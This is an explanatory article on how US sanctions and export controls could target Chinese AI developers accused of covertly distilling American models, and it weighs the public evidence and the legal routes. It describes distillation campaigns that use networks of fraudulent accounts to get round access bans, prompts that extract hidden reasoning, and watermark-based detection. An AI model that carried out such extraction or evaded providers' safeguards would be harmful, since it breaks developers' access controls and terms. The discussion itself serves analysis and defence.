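# How US Treasury sanctions could apply to Chinese AI models

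## What did Bessent threaten in July 2026, and what do the terms mean?

Several Chinese companies publish their artificial intelligence models for anyone to download. American developers accuse some of these companies of training their models on answers collected from American models, a practice known as distillation. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said twice in two days that the United States could respond with sanctions. His two statements differ in ways that matter legally.

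Bessent made the first threat on 21 July, in an interview with Fox Business. If the government saw overseas models "stealing from our great companies", he said, "we have the ability to sanction them". According to MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, he said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, or traces that point to the model a text came from, and that the administration would look into the matter within days or weeks. Techstrong noted in *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft* that he named no company and offered no technical evidence. Bessent likened the Chinese models to counterfeit goods. He also raised the much milder option of requiring companies that deploy Chinese models to tell their customers.

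In the same interview he said that the administration supports open-source models and objects only to the theft of intellectual property. He had reason to say so. Days earlier, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). American businesses were already adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and good enough. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) notes that the news outlet Axios had reported on 20 July that the administration was considering a ban on all open-source models from China, and that officials then distanced themselves from the report.

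Bessent made the second statement in a post on X on 22 July, which Axios quoted in *White House draws new AI line on China*. He wrote that when Chinese firms carry out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" that amount to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign parties. Each entry specifies when suppliers need a licence to provide that party with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules.

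On 21 July, Bessent spoke of models that steal and of sanctioning "them". Some of the press took "them" to mean the models. Quartz wrote that the administration could sanction Chinese AI models, and the headline of Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) made the same claim. SiliconANGLE understood him to mean the companies. The post of 22 July made clear that the targets were firms, which are easier to sanction under the law because US sanctions lists chiefly name people and organisations. The post also narrowed the offence from stealing in general to secret, very large-scale distillation, and added the Entity List, which is run by the Commerce Department rather than Bessent's Treasury.

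China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied on 27 July that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that did China substantive harm. Bessent was due to represent the United States in AI talks with China that September, so the threat was also an opening position. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

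### Distillation

A developer trains a language model by showing it a great deal of text, most of it written by people, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In distillation, the training examples come from another model, usually a stronger one. Engineers call that model the teacher and the one being trained the student.

Suppose a developer wants its model to be better at analysing data. It sends the teacher a prompt containing a shop's monthly sales before and after a price rise, and asks whether the rise hurt sales and why. The teacher excludes the December peak, compares similar months, and concludes that sales fell slightly. The developer saves the prompt and answer as a training pair, then does the same with tens of thousands of other tables and questions, paying for the queries. It then trains the student on the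 pairs, adjusting the student's numbers to make it likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. If this works, the student can handle tables that were in none of the pairs, much as the teacher would.

Distillation can also take more elaborate forms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of such attacks, described prompts that told its model Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model trained on this text learns from the reasoning as well as the answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

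In all of these versions, only text passes from teacher to student. The distiller never gets the teacher's internal numbers or program code. Bessent told Fox Business that Chinese developers "try to reconstruct their code and the thought process" of American models. "Thought process" fairly describes what the reasoning prompts target, but "code" is misleading, and the difference matters when a lawyer has to specify what somebody stole.

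Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote the same week as Bessent that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and that the unacceptable kind was large, covert and aimed at proprietary American technology. Axios read the administration as treating small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of the business, and distillation through fraudulent accounts, evasive access or breach of an American company's terms of service as theft.

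Covert distillation depends mostly on getting access to the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories therefore go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and mix the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it. A single query reveals little, because any customer might send it. Anthropic's sample prompt, for example, tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The campaign becomes apparent when variations on that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

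The two kinds of distillation use the same training step but differ in permission, concealment and scale. They are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a model distilled without permission need not look any different from one distilled with it. Neither Bessent nor Kratsios gave a number for "industrial-scale" in his post. MOFCOM said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards.

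### Weights, open models and the API

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are the product of all the computing and data that went into the model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, called parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That is far too much for an ordinary computer, but a company with a rack of servers can handle it.

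A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. It keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access through an API, an online interface that takes prompts from the customer's software and returns answers. American companies offer their leading models this way. The developer can charge for each query, record what customers ask, and close accounts. API access also makes distillation possible, because a customer could use any answer to train another model.

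The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone can then download, modify and host the model independently, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) says of K3. A company can run K3 on its own servers and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. It doesn't have to send Moonshot any queries or payments, and Moonshot can't turn the copy off. Bessent and much of the press call such models "open-source", though strictly that would also mean releasing the code and data used to make the model, and many developers publish much less.

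"Using Kimi K3" can therefore describe different relationships. One American company might pay Moonshot for its API and send prompts to Moonshot's servers. Another might pay an American cloud provider that has downloaded the weights and offers the model through its own API. A third might keep a copy in its own data centre and pay nobody for the model. The model's answers could be identical in all three cases, but only the first company does regular business with Moonshot.

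A developer can keep a legal connection to copies of its model after publication, because weights usually come with a licence. For Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, Moonshot allowed free use but required the largest commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. Willison quotes the threshold as more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. A company above that threshold would have an obligation to Moonshot even if it never paid Moonshot any money.

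The public could not yet download K3's weights when Bessent spoke. Moonshot released them on 27 July, five days after his post on X. Until then, any measure that cut Americans off from Moonshot would also have stopped them from getting the weights from the company, but after the release other people had copies too.

### Sanctions and export controls

Bessent's post named two families of tools, which different departments run for different purposes.

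The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, which concern money and property, in most cases under a 1977 statute on economic emergencies. Its strongest ordinary measure against a company is blocking. As OFAC explains it, Americans must freeze any property of the target that is in the United States or in their possession or control. The target still owns the property but cannot use, move or sell it, and nobody else may deal in it without OFAC's permission. Property includes bank balances, shares, goods, contracts and intangible assets. OFAC names most blocked parties on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, and US persons generally may not do business with anyone on it. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone on US soil. Companies in which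 blocked parties own half or more are also blocked, even if the list does not name them. If OFAC listed Moonshot, an American bank would have to freeze its account, an American customer could no longer pay for its API, and an American cloud company could no longer rent it servers. OFAC can soften the effect by publishing a general licence, which permits a class of transactions, such as winding up existing contracts.

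The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US export controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and technology. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. American items remain under the regulations after they have gone abroad, so a Singaporean reseller of American chips may also need a licence. The Entity List restricts what named parties may receive under these regulations. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) says a US company can have some dealings with a listed entity, but warns it to be careful. That guidance is narrower than Axios's description of a listing as a step that would in effect cut off American access to a Chinese laboratory's models. A listing would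 make it hard for Moonshot to buy American chips, but would not by itself forbid Americans to use Kimi.

Both families work on persons and the dealings between them: payments, shipments, contracts and accounts. They suit a model behind an API fairly well, because every use is a transaction with the developer, but they suit a published model badly. An American company might have downloaded K3 at the end of July 2026 and run it in its own building ever since. If OFAC blocked Moonshot the following spring, banks would have no payment to stop. If BIS put Moonshot on the Entity List, there would be no shipment to Moonshot to license, and BIS's *Part 734* already excludes most public software from the export regulations. Identical copies of the model would also remain on many other disks, some in countries where neither department has much authority. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*,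 which favours using these powers against Chinese laboratories, concedes that blocking would "raise hard questions" for American firms with products built on such models. The hardest is whether a copy that Moonshot gave away and can no longer control is still legally Moonshot's property.

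## What is the evidence that Chinese models were distilled from American ones?

A sanctions case needs facts about a particular company. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but says each step depends on whether the government can build an evidentiary record. Most of the public evidence comes from American developers' descriptions of traffic on their own systems. Outsiders cannot inspect that traffic, and the developers compete with the companies they accuse. Government agencies have also stated conclusions, mostly without releasing the evidence behind them.

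### The developers' first disclosures

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month, Google's threat intelligence group described similar attempts against its Gemini models and said that such attempts had increased over the previous year.

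On 23 February Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs behind the queries from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, tips from other firms. The request data led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training a new model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence concerns who sent the queries and what they asked for, and Anthropic reported no tests of the finished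 Chinese models. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic later wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, whose laboratory makes the Qwen models. According to Lawfare, which covers national security law, operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That campaign was larger than the three February ones combined. Anthropic also predicted in the letter that the attacks would help Chinese companies reach advanced cyber capabilities sooner, but this is much harder to check than the number of queries.

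### The government's accusations

The White House made the charge in general terms in an April 2026 memo, saying the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, principally in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

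On 22 July Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for this purpose, which let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Researchers made the same complaint the next day, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

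The National Security Agency, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. They also repeated the charge that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

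The advisory gives a far more specific list than Kratsios's post of the American models the agencies say each company used. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know, and some details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those American models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither existed when R1 came out in January 2025, and both were released after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but they do not say so. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence that lets anyone run the model and keep its answers.

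The agencies' largest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because a company can collect an enormous amount of data and still owe most of its model's ability to other work. Testing the claim would require comparing the distilled material with everything else that went into a model, and the entries on the individual companies don't include that comparison.

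### Anthropic's September figures

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a much longer account in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and it gave totals for five of them. The totals cover widely different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the laboratories by intensity.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
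|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |

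The September column adds up to about 190 million, which Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) rounded to nearly 200 million. The 28.8 million in the letter about Alibaba should not be added to this total because the two periods overlap in May and early June.

The exchange totals measure how heavily these companies used Claude, and an unknown share of that use became training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did much the same. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

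Anthropic said more than it had in February about how the answers were used. It said that transcripts from Alibaba's campaign had helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A supplier would not normally know that about a customer. Anthropic may have learned it because the companies also used Claude for engineering work, which gave Anthropic a view of their training processes. Alibaba used Claude to develop infrastructure for building models, and SenseTime, another of the seven, used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic did not say that this was its source.

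The report fits poorly with the government's account of K3. Anthropic wrote that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. In its account, Zhipu was the company that targeted Fable, and it gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Over the ten days Anthropic described, the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests went to Opus, the line of models below Fable. Kratsios could still be right, because some of the remaining requests may have gone to Fable, and the government may have its own intelligence or records from another company. But Anthropic has the best view of Fable's traffic, and its September report did not support the most specific charge against Moonshot.

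### Watermarks and other traces

Bessent's remark about watermarks pointed to a different kind of evidence, which investigators would find in the Chinese models themselves. Strictly speaking, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer plants in a model's text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words before the model chooses each word, then makes the model more likely to choose a favoured one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but somebody with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words. If the two groups are equal in size, about 100 of every 200 words in text without a watermark will be favoured, and a count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand passages.

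*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that student models trained on a teacher's watermarked answers pick up a faint version of the watermark's bias. With access to a student's weights, the researchers could detect this bias when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, with a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so outsiders could in principle run such a test on it. They would need the teacher's watermark key, and the teacher must have been watermarking its answers when Moonshot collected them. Anthropic's September list of defences includes traffic analysis, classifiers, summarised reasoning and identity checks, but not watermarking.

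Bessent may have meant something looser. In January 2026, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes referred to itself as Claude. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign that Moonshot trained the model on data from Anthropic. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the data. People paste Claude's answers into forums, code repositories and public datasets, and any developer that collects text from the web will pick some of them up. If Moonshot was forwarding API requests to Claude, as Anthropic later reported, some of the responses users saw may also have come from Claude itself. Testing the downloaded weights would rule out that possibility.

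A model's writing style gives subtler clues about its teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues' *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but that students did reproduce their teachers' typical order of nouns, verbs and adjectives. The study chose from a fixed list of possible teachers, which a real investigator would not have. A model may also have learned from several teachers, or from another student. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. If K2.5 had absorbed some of Claude's habits, Inkling could have inherited them without Thinking Machines ever querying Claude.

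Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a teacher's text, or text derived from it, was in the training data. To show how the text got there, a company would need a mark that never appeared in public. For instance, it could plant a distinctive, harmless error only in the answers it gives to suspect accounts, then look for that error in the next Chinese release. The September advisory recommends altering answers to suspected distillers, though the stated purpose is to make the answers less useful.

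### Moonshot's denial and the fifteen days

Moonshot's fullest denial came the day before Kratsios's post. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, rejected the rumour that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited original changes to its architecture. K3 uses less computation to relate each word to the words before it, and it has a new way of passing information between its layers. It also activates only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time. Moonshot says that such changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

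*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes K3's efficiency gains to these changes. Even Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who attacked K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. But the architecture determines how efficiently a model learns, not what data it is trained on. Moonshot could have designed everything Huang described and still have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers. Huang reportedly denied that K3 was a replica, which is narrower than denying that any of its training data came from Claude.

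Timing is a better answer to Kratsios. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, who pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in fifteen days. Other sources date K3's launch to 16 July, which would add only one day.

Xia is right about pre-training, which accounts for most of what goes into a model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a model learns from enormous quantities of text in pre-training, and that the developer then refines it in post-training with selected examples and reinforcement learning. Nobody designs and pre-trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks, so K3's pre-training did not benefit from Fable's public release.

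Post-training on Fable's answers could fit in the time available. Suppose Moonshot had collected 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. When explaining one of his company's techniques, Huang used the example of a training set of 20 trillion tokens, which is 20,000 times as large. A cluster that needed 100 days to work through that set could in principle get through the billion in under ten minutes. Filtering the answers, repeating the training and checking the result would take days. Moonshot could also have collected the answers quickly. MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day, and Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

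So K3 could have been trained on some of Fable's answers late in its development, but it could not have been built mainly on them. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that distillation occupies a small window of training and that concerns about it are largely overblown. A small window can still matter, because a model learns much of its skill at long coding tasks and at using software tools in post-training, and the distillers were after those skills. But reinforcement learning is slow, since the model has to produce and test many answers of its own, and fifteen days would have left little time for it.

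Access to Fable before 1 July would weaken Xia's argument. Developers often let selected customers try a model early, and one of them might have passed on its answers. The agencies do not mention this in their entry on Moonshot. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

The easier way to avoid the timing problem is to accuse Moonshot of distilling earlier Claude models instead of Fable. That accusation also fits the published record much better than the one Kratsios made. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest, and Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February 2026, early enough for the answers to be used in training K3. Some of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May to July probably came after K3's launch, too late to have contributed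 to the model that reviewers tested in mid-July.

China's commerce ministry made a broader argument about timing in July. It said that the grounds for sanctions were "fabricated" and that Washington ignored how close together Chinese and American models are released, and that some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities. Moonshot's K3 did top a public ranking for front-end programming. That lead shows that Moonshot did more than copy, but a distilled model can surpass the original at one skill if its developer adds other data and further training. The Georgetown University research centre CSET, introducing its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), noted that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that both countries practise it widely. In September the ministry again said the charge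 had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

### Queries, broken terms and borrowed ability

The accusation that a Chinese model was "stolen" from an American one combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported claim is that Chinese companies sent American models huge numbers of queries designed to produce training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported extraction attempts. Anthropic has given dates, volumes and targets for individual companies, but nobody independent has checked its attributions. It found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the split between companies is less certain than the total.

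If the attributions are right, most of this querying also broke the American companies' terms. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that used accounts under false names broke the rules simply by gaining access. Some cases are less clear. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations, and it may have had no agreement with Anthropic that covered those transcripts. A laboratory can also learn from GPT-oss-20b without an account. Whether a breach of terms amounts to theft is a separate legal question.

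Far less is known about how much of any Chinese model's ability came from the queries. Just Security concedes that the gain from a given campaign is difficult to measure from the outside. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own research, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gave no figures. Those experiments would also show only what such data can do. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. For K3, only Moonshot has the training data and earlier versions of the model needed to do this.

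## Which emergency powers could Treasury use against a Chinese AI developer?

Treasury could try to block Moonshot or another accused developer under an existing executive order against foreign cyber theft and intrusion. Distillation through a paid API easily fits most of the order's terms, but it is doubtful whether collecting a model's answers counts as "misappropriation", the order's word for theft. The president could avoid this doubt by signing a new order written for distillation. Both routes depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, place at the centre of modern US sanctions.

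### From a declared emergency to a frozen account

IEEPA, which OFAC reprints in *International Emergency Economic Powers*, gives the president powers only after he declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and he can use the powers only against that threat. He must report to Congress immediately and every six months afterwards, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.

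The president next signs an executive order that defines the punishable conduct and leaves the Treasury secretary to decide who has committed it. OFAC gathers evidence on a particular company, Treasury consults the State and Justice departments, and OFAC adds the company to the SDN List. The block takes effect immediately. Treasury doesn't need a court's permission, and it gives no warning because a company that knew what was coming could move its money first. IEEPA also allows the government to block property during an investigation, so Treasury could freeze a developer's American accounts before deciding whether to list it.

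Two existing national emergencies might cover distillation, in which case President Trump could act against distillers without declaring a new one. President Obama declared the first in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and Trump extended it for another year in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). President Biden declared the second in August 2023 over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Treasury uses it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Trump renewed it in August 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). A sanctioned company might argue that a customer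 who breaks a supplier's terms is a different threat from those the two emergencies address.

### How far blocking reaches

A block freezes property in place. If Treasury blocked Moonshot, an American cloud company holding a prepaid balance for it would have to stop the service and could not refund the unused money without a licence from OFAC.

Under its 50 per cent rule, OFAC adds together the stakes that all blocked parties hold in a company, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in its *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). If OFAC had listed two investors, one with 30 per cent of a laboratory and the other with 25, the laboratory would be blocked even if neither investor controlled it and OFAC had never accused it of anything. The rule also covers indirect ownership. CTILS's *U.S. Sanctions Evasion Crackdown* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese companies, repeats OFAC's example,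 in which a blocked person owns half of company A and A owns half of company B. B is blocked too, although the person's economic share of it is only a quarter.

The rule does not block a listed company's owners. If Alibaba kept its Qwen team in a separate company, OFAC could list that company without blocking Alibaba, whose shopping and cloud businesses have customers worldwide.

Selling shares to a friendly party is a poor way to avoid sanctions. In June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of about $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had managed money for the blocked Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov through his nephew. The firm had legal advice that ownership was below the threshold, but OFAC looked at who really controlled and benefited from the investment.

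An American company can owe a civil penalty for dealing with a blocked party even if it didn't know about the block. IEEPA sets the maximum at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Treasury adjusts the fixed sum for inflation, and it was $377,700 in 2025. A company that paid Moonshot $10 million for API access after a block could therefore owe $20 million. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. In 2024, Congress extended the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten.

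Treasury can penalise or sanction foreign banks and suppliers even though they don't have to follow the rules for US persons. IEEPA makes it unlawful to "cause a violation", so OFAC could penalise a Singaporean bank that sent a dollar payment for Moonshot through New York, because the payment would make an American bank handle blocked property. Treasury can also add a foreign supplier to the sanctions list if the executive order covers people who give a blocked company material support. A Malaysian data centre that rented servers to Moonshot could then be listed even if it took payment in ringgit.

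A president can go further and threaten to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handle certain business at all. Biden did this to banks that served Russia's military industry. Chinese banks might find it hard to comply. In May 2026 China's commerce ministry issued its first order forbidding compliance with US sanctions, which covered those on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. If the ministry did the same for an AI developer, a Chinese bank could break Chinese law by dropping the developer as a customer or lose its dollar business by keeping it.

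### The existing cyber order

Treasury could now use Obama's Executive Order 13694. The original order (Federal Register, 2015) covered cyber activity that caused "a significant misappropriation" of things such as trade secrets, funds or economic resources for commercial advantage. The version that Biden's White House issued in January 2025 is broader because it removes the word "significant" and replaces trade secrets with "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information". Treasury therefore does not have to show that a model's answers are trade secrets, which it would have to do under the 2022 intellectual property sanctions law, PAIPA.

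Most of the remaining elements are easy to meet. Under OFAC's guidance for the 2015 order, almost anything done mainly by computer counts as cyber-enabled, which certainly includes automated API queries. The activity must originate from, or be directed by, people located wholly or substantially outside the United States. A Chinese laboratory directing a network of accounts meets that test even if some accounts run through American servers. Training a rival product is plainly a commercial purpose.

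Treasury must also find that the activity is reasonably likely to result in, or has materially contributed to, a threat to national security, foreign policy, or the country's "economic health or financial stability". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the queries took place, since nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the queries improved their models. But judges seldom overrule the government's view of what threatens the country, and Treasury could point to the Chinese military's use of Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security.

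Misappropriation is the difficult element. Treasury would argue that American developers sell answers subject to conditions, and that a laboratory using false names obtains something the seller had refused to sell to it. The laboratory would reply that it paid for the answers and that the developer still has its model. The answers are hardly confidential, because a developer will sell similar ones to almost any customer outside the countries it excludes. The usual commercial terms also give the customer any rights that exist in the answers. If breaking the conditions of sale were enough, a foreign company could commit misappropriation by letting too many employees share a software subscription, and nobody reads the order that way.

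Treasury's argument is stronger for material that a model's developer tries to withhold. Some of the distillers' prompts were meant to extract Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic shows users only in summary. That hidden reasoning is much closer to "business confidential information" than an ordinary answer about sales figures is.

Another clause, added in the 2025 rewrite, covers "gaining or attempting to gain unauthorized access" to a US person's computers, regardless of what the laboratory took. A Chinese laboratory with Claude accounts under false names has access that Anthropic has refused it. Just Security makes a similar point about criminal law, where the false credentials may fit the federal hacking statute more directly than the trade-secret laws. Unauthorized access is probably Treasury's best legal theory under the existing order, but it has two weaknesses. First, this clause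 requires the threat to be "significant", a requirement that does not apply to misappropriation. Second, the laboratory could cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court read the hacking statute narrowly and held that a police officer who took a bribe to look something up in a database he was entitled to enter had not violated the statute. That ruling interprets a different text, and the officer had not lied about who he was, but it would still help a laboratory argue that misusing a working account is not the same as breaking in.

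The order also covers people and companies connected to the main offender. A company abroad can be listed for using misappropriated information that it received from someone else, but only if it knew how the information was obtained. SenseTime bought its Claude transcripts from vendors, so Treasury would need evidence that SenseTime knew how the vendors obtained them. The order also covers attempts, so it could apply to Zhipu, which tried to distil Fable and gave up. Resellers who supplied the accounts could be listed for their support. Senior executives and directors of a blocked laboratory could be listed without any finding that they took part in the distillation.

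Treasury cannot use this order to sanction American resellers, because Trump limited it to foreign persons in June 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*). An American who sold accounts to a Chinese laboratory might still face prosecution.

Treasury has used the order in cases where the wrongdoing was much clearer and the offender was not the victim's paying customer. In January 2025 it listed Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology for a direct role in the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telecoms networks, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). In February 2026 it listed the Russian company Operation Zero, which had bought stolen hacking tools built for the US government and its allies. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that the State Department used PAIPA for the first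 time in the same action. King & Spalding reported that the man who sold the tools, a former manager at an American defence contractor, had pleaded guilty and received 87 months in prison. The first case shows that Treasury will list a Chinese technology company under the order, and the second shows that it will list a buyer of stolen information that did no hacking itself.

### An order written for distillation

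Just Security accepts that the cyber order might cover distillation, but argues for a new IEEPA order because it would send a clearer message and give Treasury milder tools than a full block. The new order could bar American cloud companies from renting named laboratories computing power for AI training, but leave other business with them legal. An American company could still pay Moonshot for Kimi, and Moonshot could keep its bank accounts. Treasury could also block the executives and engineers who ran a distillation campaign, or the resellers who supplied the accounts, without blocking the laboratory.

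OFAC can soften a block with a general licence, so the cyber order's lack of milder tools matters less than it seems. OFAC could list Moonshot and on the same day permit every transaction except the rental of computing power. The president can also add to the cyber emergency without declaring a new one, as Trump did in January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, which provided for rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. An amendment banning cloud services for distillers would be a modest extension of that order.

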